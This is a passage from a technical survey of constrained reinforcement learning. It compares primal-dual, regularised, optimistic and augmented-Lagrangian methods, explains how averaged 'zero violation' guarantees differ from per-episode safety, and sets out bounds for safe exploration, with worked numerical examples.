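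A plot of accumulated violation can mislead even when it uses the right measure. Under the strong measures, the standard method's curves seemed to flatten over the simulated period, which would suggest that violations were dying out. But Müller and colleagues looked at the individual policies and saw that the oscillations persisted, so the total would keep growing in proportion to the number of episodes.

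The simulation shows that cancellation can occur in an ordinary small problem, but not how common it is, because Müller and colleagues designed the constraint to conflict with the reward. They also chose the regularised method's settings by experiment. With the settings from their theorem, the benefit would have taken many more episodes to appear. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* tests the algorithm by Ding and colleagues on a problem with one state and two actions. The policies oscillated there too, even though the theorem about their average applies to that algorithm.

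### What "zero violation" counts

Some papers promise zero constraint violation from a primal-dual method. The usual technique is to train on a stricter limit, d − κ. Adding up the multiplier updates then gives

average excess over d ≤ λ_end/(KN) − κ.

If κ is at least λ_end/(KN), the right side is zero or negative and the average meets the true limit. In the two-action run of 1,000 updates, λ_end/(KN) is about 0.01, so a training limit of 0.49 is enough:

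| Training limit | Average cost | Policies that always take the risk | Weak violation of the true limit | Strong violation of the true limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 510 of 1,000 | 10 | 255 |
| 0.49 | 0.50 | 500 of 1,000 | 0 | 250 |

The weak violation disappears, but the strong violation falls by only 2%. Ding and colleagues prove a result of this type, showing that the positive part of the average excess is zero with a suitably tightened constraint and enough updates.

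*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) gives a guarantee for a single final policy. Its algorithm updates an occupancy measure directly, averages it over the run and derives a policy from the average. The algorithm learns from a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action it is given, so it never has to run an episode with its intermediate policies. Tightening the constraint by an amount proportional to 1/√N gives a final policy whose expected cost is within the limit. This expectation is also taken over the randomness of training, so the policy from one particular run may still break the limit.

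Bai and colleagues tested the algorithm on a queue with one server and a buffer for five customers. On average over 200 runs, the tightened version satisfied both constraints by a margin and achieved about the same reward as the version without tightening. But in their motivating examples, power systems and autonomous vehicles, a violation could be catastrophic even if the average over training runs was good.

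*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses "zero" in a stricter sense. One of its two algorithms starts from a known safe policy and solves linear programmes. With high probability, every policy it follows meets the limit. The other is a primal-dual algorithm for cases where no safe policy is known in advance. Its violation is "bounded", meaning that it stays below a constant however many episodes the agent runs. This violation is the positive part of a sum over episodes, so episodes under the limit can offset episodes over it, which the first algorithm's guarantee doesn't rely on.

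The primal-dual algorithm even relies on cancellation. It tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√k by episode k. The total tightening over N episodes grows roughly as √N, and the resulting slack offsets the excess that builds up while the agent is still learning about its environment. The paper's comparison table lists the zero and the constant in the same "Constraint violation" column, although the zero applies to every episode and the constant applies to a running total.

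### When an average is enough

Some limits apply to a total or an average, such as limits on gradual wear or a factory's annual emissions. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* mentions a wireless network that must keep its average connectivity above a target, and Bai and colleagues mention limits on the average power of wireless sensors. For these limits, the weak violation is the right measure and the strong one is needlessly strict.

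The cost function must then measure the harm itself. Suppose that a limit of 25 applies to the average load on a part, but damage grows with the square of the load. Loads of 45 and 5 average 25, yet they cause 45² + 5² = 2,050 units of damage, whereas two loads of 25 cause 1,250. Using the squared load as the cost would make the average track the damage. No such change to the cost helps when the harm falls on different people, because a careful episode does nothing for someone injured in an earlier one.

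When violations occur also matters. Efroni and colleagues distinguish their setting from true budget problems, in which learning stops as soon as the budget runs out. For example, a sensor that drains its battery in the first month can't use power it would have saved in the second.

The multiplier bound holds after every update, so it can show how large a reserve such a system needs. If λ starts at zero, the running total is never more than λ/K above the allowance. In the two-action run with a step size of 0.1, the largest excess is 10 units of cost, however long training continues. With a step size of 0.01, the excess reaches 100, so a plant that can't go that far over and make up for it later would exhaust its allowance before the average recovered.

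## Can the last policy be guaranteed instead of the average?

Designers usually deploy the policy they have when training ends, and bounds on averages don't cover that policy. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated two-legged walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several runs, but in a single run the agent kept switching between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which met it. Which behavior a user got would depend on when training stopped.

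A method has last-iterate convergence if the current policy itself approaches the best policy within the limit. In the definition that Müller and colleagues use, this means

J(π\*) − J(π_k) → 0 and (J_C(π_k) − d)₊ → 0

as the number of updates k grows. A rate then states how many updates it takes until both errors are at most ε. Researchers have proved such results in three main ways: they add curvature to the Lagrangian, let each update anticipate the next gradient, or train the policy almost fully for every multiplier.

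### Regularising the policy and the multiplier

Regularisation gives the Lagrangian the curvature that it lacks in the two-action example:

L_τ(π, λ) = L(π, λ) + τH(π) + (τ/2)λ².

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is highest when the policy spreads its choices evenly. The multiplier λ is chosen to minimise L_τ, so the λ² term pulls it towards zero. The parameter τ > 0 sets the strength of both terms. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that L_τ has exactly one saddle point, (π\*_τ, λ\*_τ).

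In the simplified form that Müller and colleagues analyse, each round has three steps:

1. Evaluate the current policy. Q_k(s, a) is the expected future reward minus λ_k times cost, with a bonus of −τ log π_k(a|s) for every action taken, including the first.
2. Set π_{k+1}(a|s) in proportion to π_k(a|s) exp(ηQ_k(s, a)).
3. Set λ_{k+1} to (1 − ητ)λ_k + η(J_C(π_k) − d), cut off at 0 and at a cap λ_max.

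Because of the bonus, step 2 raises the old probability to the power 1 − ητ, just as step 3 scales the old multiplier by 1 − ητ. Both updates therefore slightly reduce the influence of earlier rounds each time they are applied.

The proofs measure the distance to the regularised saddle point by

Φ_k = Σ w(s) KL(π\*_τ(·|s) ‖ π_k(·|s)) + ½(λ\*_τ − λ_k)²,

where w(s) measures how often π\*_τ visits state s. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL compares two sets of action probabilities and is zero only if they are equal. For a constant C, the bound has the form

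Φ_{k+1} ≤ (1 − ητ)ᵏ Φ₁ + Cη/τ.

Each update removes a share of about ητ of the distance Φ, but because the step is finite, it can also add an error of order η². The two effects balance when Φ is about η/τ, which accounts for the remainder Cη/τ.

In the two-action example, the term −(τ/2)(p − 0.5)² can stand in for entropy, since both are highest at p = 0.5. Simultaneous updates then multiply the squared distance from the new resting point by (1 − ητ)² + η² at each step. With η = τ = 0.1 this factor is 0.9901, so the squared distance halves about every 70 steps, whereas it doubled at about that rate without regularisation. The step size must still be small relative to τ. With τ = 0.1, the run spirals outwards if η is above 0.198.

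### The steady violation

Regularisation also moves the resting point. Setting both slopes of L_τ to zero gives

1 − λ − τ(p − 0.5) = 0,  p − 0.5 − τλ = 0,

so λ = 1/(1 + τ²) and p = 0.5 + τ/(1 + τ²). With τ = 0.1, the run settles at λ ≈ 0.990 and p ≈ 0.599. Its cost stays 0.099 above the limit for as long as training continues. A cycle between p = 0.25 and p = 0.75 exceeds the limit by only 0.08 on average, so the steadier run actually commits more strong violation here. Its weak violation grows just as fast.

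The λ² term alone causes this excess. It makes the multiplier decay continually, so the multiplier can hold its value only if the cost stays above the limit. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, show that the regularised solution exceeds each limit by τ times its multiplier if the cap λ_max is high enough. The excess is therefore largest in tasks that need a large multiplier. If the risky action earned 10 instead of 1, then with τ = 0.1 the multiplier would stall at 5, half of what it needs to be, and the agent would take the risky action every time.

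A smaller τ reduces the violation but slows training. Setting η = τ gives nearly the fastest convergence in the example:

| τ and η | Resting p | Steady violation | Updates to halve the squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.599 | 0.099 | 70 |
| 0.01 | 0.510 | 0.010 | 6,900 |
| 0.001 | 0.501 | 0.001 | 693,000 |

Designers can instead keep τ and tighten the limit used in training. With τ = 0.1 and a training limit of 0.4, the example settles at exactly p = 0.5 and λ = 1. The required tightening is τλ\*. Designers rarely know λ\*, but Slater's condition gives an upper bound on it, and therefore a safe amount of tightening. Too much tightening reduces reward: a training limit of 0.3 would lower p to 0.401. Ding and colleagues prove that, for small enough ε and a long enough run, suitable tightening can make the last policy satisfy the true limit while keeping its return within ε of the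 optimum.

The size of the bias also determines the rate. Ding and colleagues shrink τ as ε² and η as ε⁴. Since the contraction takes about 1/(ητ) updates, they need about ε⁻⁶ updates. Their proof covers a single constraint. Müller and colleagues extend the result to several constraints, but they use a cap λ_max that grows as 1/ε, which raises the number of updates to ε⁻¹⁰. Tran and colleagues keep the cap fixed, so τ only has to shrink as fast as ε. With exact policy evaluation, their bounds imply about ε⁻⁴ updates. Their own theorems cover agents that must also explore an unknown environment, and in that setting they reduce the number of episodes from ε⁻¹⁴ to ε⁻⁶.

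### Optimistic gradients

Optimistic methods damp the cycle without moving the solution. They replace the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which amounts to assuming that the latest change will continue. For the distances x = p − 0.5 and y = λ − 1 in the two-action example, the updates become

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η(2yₖ − yₖ₋₁),  yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + η(2xₖ − xₖ₋₁).

The ordinary gradient step is at right angles to the line from the current point to the saddle point, and the correction turns the step towards the saddle point. With η = 0.1, the squared distance to the saddle point halves about every 68 steps, and p approaches 0.5 instead of 0.599.

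The optimistic multiplier update adds η(J_C(πₖ) − J_C(πₖ₋₁)) to the basic rule. This is proportional control with the same gain as the integral term. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that for some problems no combination of one optimistic and one ordinary update converges, so changing only the multiplier and leaving the policy algorithm alone may not be enough. In the two-action example with simultaneous updates, making only λ optimistic cancels almost all of the outward drift but leaves a cycle. PID control can stop that cycle because its proportional gain can be much larger than η.

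Moskovitz and colleagues prove that the last iterate of ReLOAD converges with several constraints, but they give no rate in ε for constrained decision problems. Their proof applies to updates of the occupancy measure, in which the Lagrangian is linear. Müller and colleagues object that these updates have no efficient implementation. The practical version of ReLOAD updates the policy instead, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

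Ding and colleagues prove a convergence rate for an optimistic method that works on the policy directly. It takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and applies that gradient from the starting point. The error shrinks by a factor of 1 + C per update, so the number of updates grows with log(1/ε), much more slowly than ε⁻⁶, but C can be tiny. For ten equally likely starting states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1, and with the unspecified constant in their formula set to 1, C is below 10⁻¹⁹. The progress guaranteed by the theorem is then negligible over any feasible run.

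The method did much better in the experiment than this bound suggests. Every algorithm used a step size of 0.1. The optimistic method barely oscillated and reached the highest reward, while the regularised method, with τ = 0.08, oscillated at first and settled at a slightly lower reward. Both met the constraint at the end, but the last policy of the standard primal-dual method violated it. PID control was also steady but reached a much lower reward, although a shared step size is a weak test of a controller that needs tuning.

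### Dual descent with a nearly solved inner problem

In the two-action example, entropy replaces plain dual descent's jump between always risky and always safe with a smooth curve:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(1−λ)/τ)).

Each multiplier now has a single best policy, so the correct multiplier (λ = 1) determines the correct policy (p = 0.5), which it could not do before. The multiplier must be accurate, especially when τ is small. At λ = 0.9, p is 0.73 if τ = 0.1 but above 0.999 if τ = 0.01.

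*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, published in October 2026, builds on this idea. Its algorithm works as follows:

1. Starting from the previous policy, take K natural policy gradient steps on reward minus λ times cost plus τ times entropy.
2. Measure the cost of the resulting policy.
3. Set λ to (1 − βμ)λ + β(J_C − d), cut off at 0 and at a cap, where β is the multiplier's step size and μ the strength of its regularisation.
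4. After T rounds, hold λ fixed, train a policy for J more steps and deploy it.

If K grows as log(1/ε), the policy nearly solves each inner problem, and the whole procedure takes about ε⁻² policy gradient evaluations. The entropy term, weighted by τ, lowers reward by order τ, while the multiplier term, weighted separately by μ, causes a constraint violation of order μ. Without the multiplier term, the steady violation disappears, but the bound on evaluations rises to ε⁻⁴.

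The augmented Lagrangian adds curvature without this bias, because its quadratic penalty is zero when the cost is exactly at the limit. In *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) alternate between nearly solving the penalised problem and updating the multiplier with a step size of half the penalty strength. With a penalty strength of 8, the two-action example produces policies at p = 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, with the excess halving each time. The excesses of these policies add up to only 0.25, but that total leaves out the policies the agent passes through while solving each penalised problem. The method needs about ε⁻² multiplier updates and ε⁻⁶ policy gradient evaluations.

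### From dual descent to primal-dual training

With K = 1, the October 2026 algorithm takes one policy step per multiplier update, which is ordinary primal-dual training with regularisation. One step can be enough to keep the policy near the best one for the current λ, because λ changes only slightly in each round and the previous policy is already close. The proof gives a rate of about ε⁻⁵ for this method.

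A well-solved start improves the rate. Suppose that the policy's log-probabilities differ from those of its current target by at most E. If the target stays still, one policy step reduces the error to at most E²γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 this is 99E², which is an improvement only if E is below about 0.01. The algorithm therefore first trains the policy almost fully for the initial multiplier, and small steps in λ then keep E small. The rate becomes

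ε^(−(2 + 3/2^K)),

which is ε⁻³·⁵ for one policy step per round, ε⁻²·⁷⁵ for two and about ε⁻²·⁴ for three. As K grows, it approaches the ε⁻² of dual descent, so a few policy steps per round recover most of the benefit of solving the inner problem.

The paper illustrates the method on a two-armed bandit, the problem with one state and two actions on which the standard primal-dual method oscillated. The risky action has a reward and a cost of 1, the safe action has a reward and a cost of 0, and the cost limit is 0.3. Over 1,000 updates, the method with K = 1 settled close to the optimum. However, this is an easy test of the tracking argument because, with a single state, actions don't affect later states. One regularised policy step with the chosen step size therefore solves the inner problem exactly, so the plot in effect shows full dual descent.

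Two small grid problems, with 21 and 25 states, test the tracking itself. On both, the method converged faster than five other last-iterate methods, all tuned by grid search, and did not oscillate.

### Comparing the rates

The following results assume exact policy evaluation and a finite problem without function approximation:

| Method | Updates for an error of ε | Constraints | Coverage needed | Other conditions |
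|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLOAD (Moskovitz and colleagues) | no rate given | several | no | proof covers occupancy measures |
| Regularised (Ding and colleagues) | ε⁻⁶ | one | no, but see below | minimum probability for every action |
| Optimistic (Ding and colleagues) | log²(1/ε) | one | yes | unique optimal state visits, possibly huge constants |
| Regularised (Müller and colleagues) | ε⁻¹⁰ | several | no | episodes of fixed length |
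| Augmented Lagrangian (Lu and colleagues) | ε⁻⁶ | several | yes | nearly solved inner problem |
| Dual descent (October 2026) | ε⁻² | several | no | nearly solved inner problem |
| One policy step per round (October 2026) | ε⁻⁵ | several | no | final training at a fixed λ |
| The same after a well-solved start | ε⁻³·⁵ | several | no | final training at a fixed λ |

The coverage assumption requires every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state. Every policy then visits every state, so training can correct mistakes anywhere. A robot would have to start some episodes in the middle of a hazard. Even if a simulator allows this, a uniform start over a million states gives each one a probability of only 10⁻⁶, and constants that depend on the inverse of this probability become very large.

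*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* lists coverage as a requirement of the regularised method by Ding and colleagues, but Ding and colleagues say the method doesn't need an exploratory starting distribution, and their theorem doesn't assume one. The October paper's grid experiments use a uniform starting distribution, so they satisfy the coverage assumption even though the paper's theorems don't need it.

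At ε = 0.1, a rate of ε⁻¹⁰ suggests 10 billion updates and a rate of ε⁻³·⁵ about 3,200. Halving the error would multiply the first count by 1,024 and the second by about 11. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which can matter more than the exponents. For example, the step size allowed in dual descent contains a factor of (1 − γ)³, which is one millionth at γ = 0.99.

### Violations before convergence

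Even with a guarantee on the last policy, the policies before it can still break the limit. Suppose regularised dual descent solves the two-action example with τ = β = 0.1, no regularisation of the multiplier, and λ starting at zero. The policies approach p = 0.5 smoothly from above, so they all break the limit. Their total excess is 10, as much as plain dual descent built up with the same step size before λ first passed 1, so regularisation removes only the alternation that followed.

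The proofs rely on small multiplier steps, which can even lead to large early violations. If λ starts at zero, the strong violation is at least the final multiplier divided by β. The simple October method uses a β of order ε⁴. At ε = 0.1 and ignoring constants, reaching λ = 1 requires a strong violation of at least 10,000, equivalent to 20,000 policies that always take the risky action in the two-action example. If training begins from a well-solved policy, β is of order ε²·⁵ and the minimum violation falls to about 316. But λ is zero at that point, so the starting policy has been trained on reward and entropy alone and ignores cost.

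The bandit settings show the same pattern. With β = τ = μ = 0.01 and λ starting at zero, the update equations imply that roughly the first 140 policies take the risky action almost every time and incur more than three times the permitted cost. The run then settles about 0.01 above the limit because the multiplier is regularised. The total excess over the 950 rounds is about 110.

Starting with a large multiplier can avoid the early excess. If dual descent in the two-action example starts at λ = 2, every policy stays below the limit, with a total loss of 10 in reward. This works because each policy in the example is fully trained for its multiplier, whereas an untrained neural network may be unsafe however large the multiplier is.

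Convergence doesn't imply that the total violation is finite. If policy k exceeds the limit by 1/√k, the violation tends to zero, but the first 10,000 policies still accumulate a strong violation of almost 200. Zuo, Wang and He (2026) address this in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* by shrinking the regularisation and a safety margin together. The margin shrinks no faster than the errors it must cover, so the remaining violations add up to a nearly constant total. A margin that offset the errors only in the overall sum would bound only the weak violation.

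### How far the proofs reach towards neural networks

Several of these results extend to log-linear policies, which compute a score for each action as a weighted sum of fixed features and turn the scores into probabilities. These policies can handle many states with few parameters, but the features must represent the values used in each update very accurately. For the ε⁻³·⁵ rate, the largest error in these values can be at most of order ε⁴, or 0.0001 at ε = 0.1. Ding and colleagues require a mean squared error of order ε⁸, and because that error is squared, the two conditions are closer than the different exponents make them look.

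Tran and colleagues allow more general functions for estimating values, but their policies are still log-linear. Their error bound includes a term proportional to the cube root of the policy's approximation error. With episodes of 10 steps and ξ = 1, an approximation error of 0.001 adds about 4.6 to the bound, ignoring logarithmic factors, when an episode's total cost can't exceed 10. They leave neural networks for both values and policies to future work.

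Some proofs cover broader policy classes by assuming Fisher non-degeneracy, which roughly means that every change in the parameters must noticeably change the action probabilities. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* points out that even log-linear policies fail this condition, because adding the same amount to every action's score leaves those probabilities unchanged.

The evidence for neural networks is therefore experimental. Moskovitz and colleagues had to adapt the optimistic gradient because consecutive batches contain different states, which makes their gradients hard to compare. ReLOAD keeps a copy of the previous value network and evaluates both networks on the current batch. On five simulated control tasks chosen because standard agents oscillate on them, it ended training with a better balance of reward and violation than the basic multiplier, PID control or a fixed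 multiplier. For instance, the walker learned to move forward on its knees, which satisfied the height limit while still performing the task. Lu and colleagues combined their augmented Lagrangian with PPO on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and report results comparable to established methods such as PPO-Lagrangian. Neither experiment tests the theorems, since both used policies outside the classes the proofs cover.

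## How few violations can an agent commit while exploring an unknown environment?

Most of the last-iterate theorems assume that the algorithm can compute the exact return and cost of every policy. An agent in an unknown environment has to estimate them from its own episodes, and this causes violations that no multiplier rule can prevent.

### The limit on safe exploration

Suppose the two-action agent knows that one action costs 1 and the other costs nothing, but not which is which. The limit is 0.3. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, its expected cost is either p or 1 − p. The larger of these is at least 0.5, so any starting policy exceeds the limit by at least 0.2 in one of the two cases. This unavoidable violation can be small. Here, the agent learns which action is which from a single episode, so if it starts at p = 0.5, it exceeds the limit by 0.2 in that episode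 only. Learning takes much longer with noisy costs and many states.

Müller and colleagues (2024) point out that, without further knowledge, an agent cannot know that an action is unsafe until it has tried it at least once, so it cannot explore without violations. They attribute this limitation to the CMDP model with exploration, not to their algorithm.

The most common form of further knowledge is a policy that the designer already knows to be safe. For a racing car that must stay on the track, this could be a controller that drives very slowly. Smoothness can also help. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) requires safety in every episode and assumes that the dynamics, reward and cost are Lipschitz continuous with known constants, so similar states and actions have similar effects, and the constants limit how much the effects can differ. For example, the cost limit might be 25 and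 the cost at the current speed 15. If each extra kilometre per hour adds at most 2 to the cost, speeds up to 5 km/h higher are safe even though the agent has never tried them.

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) assumes only that a safe policy exists, and the agent does not know it in advance. The paper therefore allows violations during exploration and bounds the sum of all excesses over the limit. The limit applies at each step, so a low cost at one step cannot offset a high cost at another.

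### Why optimism breaks the limit

Most algorithms for unknown environments explore through optimism, which means they treat rarely tried actions as better than the data suggest. They count how often the agent has tried each action in each state. After n trials, the error in an average is typically proportional to 1/√n, so the algorithm adds a bonus of this size to the estimated reward and subtracts a similar term from the estimated cost. An untried action then appears to have high reward and low cost, so the agent tries it. With more trials, the bonus shrinks and the estimates approach the true values.

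If the agent overestimated the cost of a safe action, it might rule the action out and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. Optimistic cost estimates keep the best safe policy available because, with high probability, they make every safe policy look safe, though they also make some unsafe policies look safe.

The two-action example shows how the violations add up. Let the limit be 0.5 again. The agent is given the safe action's cost, 0, but must learn the risky action's cost, which is always 1. After trying the risky action n times, the agent uses the value 1 − 1/√n for its cost. It therefore takes that action with probability 0.5/(1 − 1/√n), or always if this exceeds 1. The probability is 0.625 after 25 trials and 0.556 after 100. Every one of these policies exceeds the limit, and the excess shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The strong violation is about 14 after 100 episodes,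 141 after 10,000 and 1,415 after a million, so it grows in proportion to the square root of the number of episodes.

### Bounds on the strong violation

In the table, T is the number of episodes. The bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors. Lost reward is also measured in the strong sense, so gains in some episodes do not offset losses in others.

| Method | Strong violation | Lost reward | Prior knowledge | Guarantee for the last policy |
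|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (Efroni and colleagues, 2020) | √T | √T | no safe policy needed | no |
| Augmented Lagrangian (Müller and colleagues, 2023) | √T | √T | a safe policy and its slack | no |
| Regularised primal-dual (Müller and colleagues, 2024) | T^0.93 | T^0.93 | the slack of some safe policy | yes |
| Policy optimisation (Stradi and colleagues, 2024) | √T | √T | the largest slack of any policy | no |
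| FlexDOME (Zuo and colleagues, 2026) | nearly constant | T^(5/6) | the slack of some safe policy | yes, if the environment is known |

The slack, written ξ in Slater's condition, is the amount by which a policy's expected cost stays below the limit. The methods listed with only a slack don't need the safe policy itself, but their settings depend on ξ.

The linear-programming method solves an optimistic version of the whole constrained problem before every episode. Its policies do not oscillate like those of dual methods, because it has no multiplier that can overshoot. However, the linear programme has a variable for every combination of state, action and next state, so large problems require a lot of computation.

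The 2023 method by Müller and colleagues replaces the linear programme with an augmented Lagrangian, whose quadratic penalty keeps individual policies from oscillating around the limit. The analysis requires a policy that satisfies the limit with some slack in both the real environment and the agent's estimated model, so the agent first repeats a known safe policy until the model is accurate enough. With five states, five actions, five steps per episode and a slack of 1, their formula gives roughly 300,000 such episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving the slack would quadruple that number. After this phase the agent explores optimistically, so it can still break the limit even though it knows a safe policy.

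In 2024, Müller and colleagues gave the first efficient primal-dual method with a strong-violation bound that grows more slowly than T. It combines the regularised updates with optimistic estimates, and its main computation in each episode is evaluating one policy for reward and for each constraint. Their proof also shows that the last policy converges while the agent explores. The drawback is that the bound's exponent is 13/14, so it grows almost as fast as T. The bound on the average violation per episode therefore shrinks as T^(−1/14), and halving it takes 16,384 times as many episodes. Tran and colleagues later improved this rate.

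### A multiplier with two values

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) lowered the primal-dual bound to √T in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*. Instead of updating the multiplier gradually, they set it after each episode to zero if the policy's optimistic cost estimate is within the limit, and to (L + 1)/ξ if it is not. L is the number of steps per episode, the reward per step is at most 1, and ξ is the largest slack any policy can have.

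The high value is just large enough to rule out error cancellation. By Slater's condition, λ\* is at most L/ξ, so a policy that exceeds the limit by v earns at most Lv/ξ more reward than the best safe policy. Its penalty is (L + 1)v/ξ, so its reward after the penalty is at least v/ξ lower. A policy within the limit has no penalty and gets no bonus for unused cost, so it can't beat the best safe policy. Every violation therefore counts as a loss that no other episode can offset. In the two-action example, L is 1 and ξ is 0.5, so the multiplier switches between 0 and 4.

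A multiplier that jumps like this changes the objective abruptly, so Stradi and colleagues update the policy with an algorithm built for rewards that can change arbitrarily between episodes. This algorithm keeps the total loss on the changing objective to about √T, which limits the strong violation to the same order. The theorem bounds only totals, so it does not guarantee that the last policy is safe. The designer also has to know ξ in advance, because if the assumed slack is too large, the penalty is too small to deter violations.

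### From a total to a number of unsafe episodes

If the strong violation is at most V, then at most V/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. Ignoring constants, in a run of one million episodes with ε = 0.1, a bound of √T allows at most 10,000 such episodes, or 1% of the run. A bound of T^0.93 allows about 3.7 million, which is more than the run contains. That bound becomes informative only after about 10¹⁴ episodes.

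Müller and colleagues also describe how to count episodes that break the limit by any amount. The agent trains on a limit stricter by ε, so a policy breaks the real limit only if it misses the stricter one by more than ε. For a √T method, they would set ε to about T^(−1/4). Over a million episodes, ε is about 0.03, and at most about 32,000 episodes, or 3%, are unsafe.

A bound on violations is useful only if it covers the policies that the agent runs. In *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study problems with too many states to count, where the agent has to learn features that describe how states change. To do this, it sometimes takes random actions that the learned policy would not choose. For the policies that the algorithm returns, the strong violation grows as √K over K rounds of data collection. For the policies that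 include the random actions, the best bound grows as K^(7/8). At a million rounds, √K is 1,000 and K^(7/8) is about 178,000. The second bound still leaves out some of the steps the agent takes to reach the states it samples. Zhou and colleagues state that their bounds on totals do not imply safety in each episode.

### A safety margin that shrinks over time

FlexDOME, the 2026 algorithm by Zuo and colleagues, adds a safety margin to regularised primal-dual training. In episode t, the agent trains on the limit d − κₜ, where κₜ starts large and shrinks as the agent learns. The proof bounds the violation in that episode by

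(Eₜ − κₜ)₊,

where Eₜ is the sum of the errors that could push the policy's cost above the stricter limit.

If the margins cover the errors in total but not in each episode, they bound only the weak violation. For example, if two episodes have errors of 6 and 2 and margins of 4 each, the weak violation is zero but the strong violation is 2. To bound the strong violation, the margin has to be at least as large as the error in every episode, apart from a limited number of early ones.

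How fast the margin can shrink depends on the slowest error:

| Source of the error | Rate at which it shrinks |
|---|---|
| Starting policy and multiplier | t^(−1/2) |
| Finite update steps | t^(−1/3) |
| Estimates of the environment | t^(−1/6), apart from logarithms |
| Regularisation | t^(−1/6) |

Zuo and colleagues set κₜ proportional to t^(−1/6), with a logarithmic factor and a constant large enough that κₜ eventually covers all four errors. After that, the bound on each episode's violation is zero, so the total violation stops growing.

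The margin reduces reward because it keeps the agent further below the cost limit than necessary. In the two-action example, a margin of 0.5t^(−1/6) is 0.25 after 64 episodes and 0.05 after a million. Since reward equals cost in that example, the agent loses about 60,000 in reward over the million episodes, or 12% of what the best safe policy would earn. The total loss grows as T^(5/6). Zuo and colleagues tried to balance the reward against the two errors that shrink most slowly, and report that changing the decay rates alone would not reduce the loss to √T.

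The early episodes are a more serious problem. If the margin exceeds the slack of every policy, no policy can meet the stricter limit, and the main argument does not apply. The proof therefore uses that argument only once κₜ is at most half the slack, and counts the largest possible violation in every earlier episode. The number of earlier episodes does not depend on T, which is why the bound is "near-constant", but it can be enormous. For the problem in the paper's experiments, with a 10% chance of failure, the printed formula gives about 10²⁷ episodes even if the slack is as large as the problem allows, so no feasible run would be long enough to reach the episodes where the theorem shows that the margin offers protection.

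The last-iterate theorem is also narrower than the paper's table of results suggests. It guarantees a final policy with no violation and a loss of order ε after about ε⁻⁴ updates, but its proof assumes a known environment.

### FlexDOME in experiments

Zuo and colleagues tested the algorithm on random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode. Stated in terms of cost, each step's cost equals its reward, as in the two-action example, so the constraint works against the reward. They averaged five runs of 80,000 episodes each. The limit was fixed in one setting and varied randomly from episode to episode in the other, where the agent had to estimate its average.

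With the varying limit, FlexDOME was the only method that kept the violation of individual policies near zero. The standard primal-dual method and an earlier regularised method oscillated, and their strong violation kept growing. With the fixed limit, FlexDOME was again the safest, but it lost slightly more reward than the earlier regularised method. When the team removed the regularisation, large oscillations returned, so the margin alone does not explain the result.

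These runs used a far smaller margin than the theorem requires. After 80,000 episodes, the formula still gives a margin of at least 4,900, although no episode in this problem can have a cost above 5. The team multiplied the margin by 10⁻⁵ to get about 0.05. In a separate comparison, larger margins reduced violations further but also lowered reward more. The experiments therefore support combining a moderate margin with damped updates, but the near-constant bound does not apply to them. A designer would have to tune the margin, and a poor choice during tuning could cause violations.

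### Starting from a known safe policy

If the designer knows a safe policy π̄ and an upper bound β on its cost, the agent can meet the limit from the first episode. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, describe a rule for this that treats costs optimistically in one step and pessimistically in another:

1. Choose a promising candidate policy, using optimistic cost estimates.
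2. Compute w, a pessimistic estimate of the candidate's cost. With high probability, the true cost is no higher.
3. If w exceeds d, follow π̄ with probability q = (w − d)/(w − β) and the candidate otherwise. Keep the chosen policy for the whole episode.

The expected cost is then at most qβ + (1 − q)w, which equals d. For example, suppose the limit is 25, the safe policy costs 15, and the candidate might cost as much as 45. Then q is 2/3, and the expected cost is at most 10 + 15 = 25. The candidate runs in one episode out of three and produces data that lower w. When w falls to 35, the candidate runs half the time, and when w reaches 25, the agent no longer needs the safe policy.

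In the two-action example, an agent can immediately take the unknown action with probability 0.5 if it knows that the safe action has zero cost and that no action has a cost above 1. An agent that was optimistic about the unknown action violated the constraint in every episode.

The guarantee of zero violation applies to the expected cost, which also averages over the random choice between the two policies. In the example with a limit of 25, the agent may follow a policy with an expected cost of 45 in a third of its early episodes. If one such episode could injure someone, the rule protects less than "zero violation" suggests.

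A safe policy with little slack makes learning slow. If π̄ costs 24 instead of 15, the candidate runs only once in 21 episodes at first. In earlier methods, including the one by Liu and colleagues that starts from a known safe policy, the bound on lost reward grows at least as fast as √T/ξ₀, where ξ₀ is the slack of the known policy. Zuo and Stradi improve this with a preliminary search for a safer policy. Their agent stays within the limit throughout the search, and it finds a policy with at least half the largest possible slack, ξ_max, after about 1/(ξ₀ξ_max) episodes. It then uses this policy as its new π̄. The lost reward becomes

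√T/ξ_max + 1/(ξ₀ξ_max).

With ξ₀ = 0.01, ξ_max = 1 and a million episodes, this is about 1,100 instead of 100,000, ignoring other factors. They also prove that no algorithm with the same safety guarantee can improve the dependence on T and the two slacks by more than logarithmic factors.

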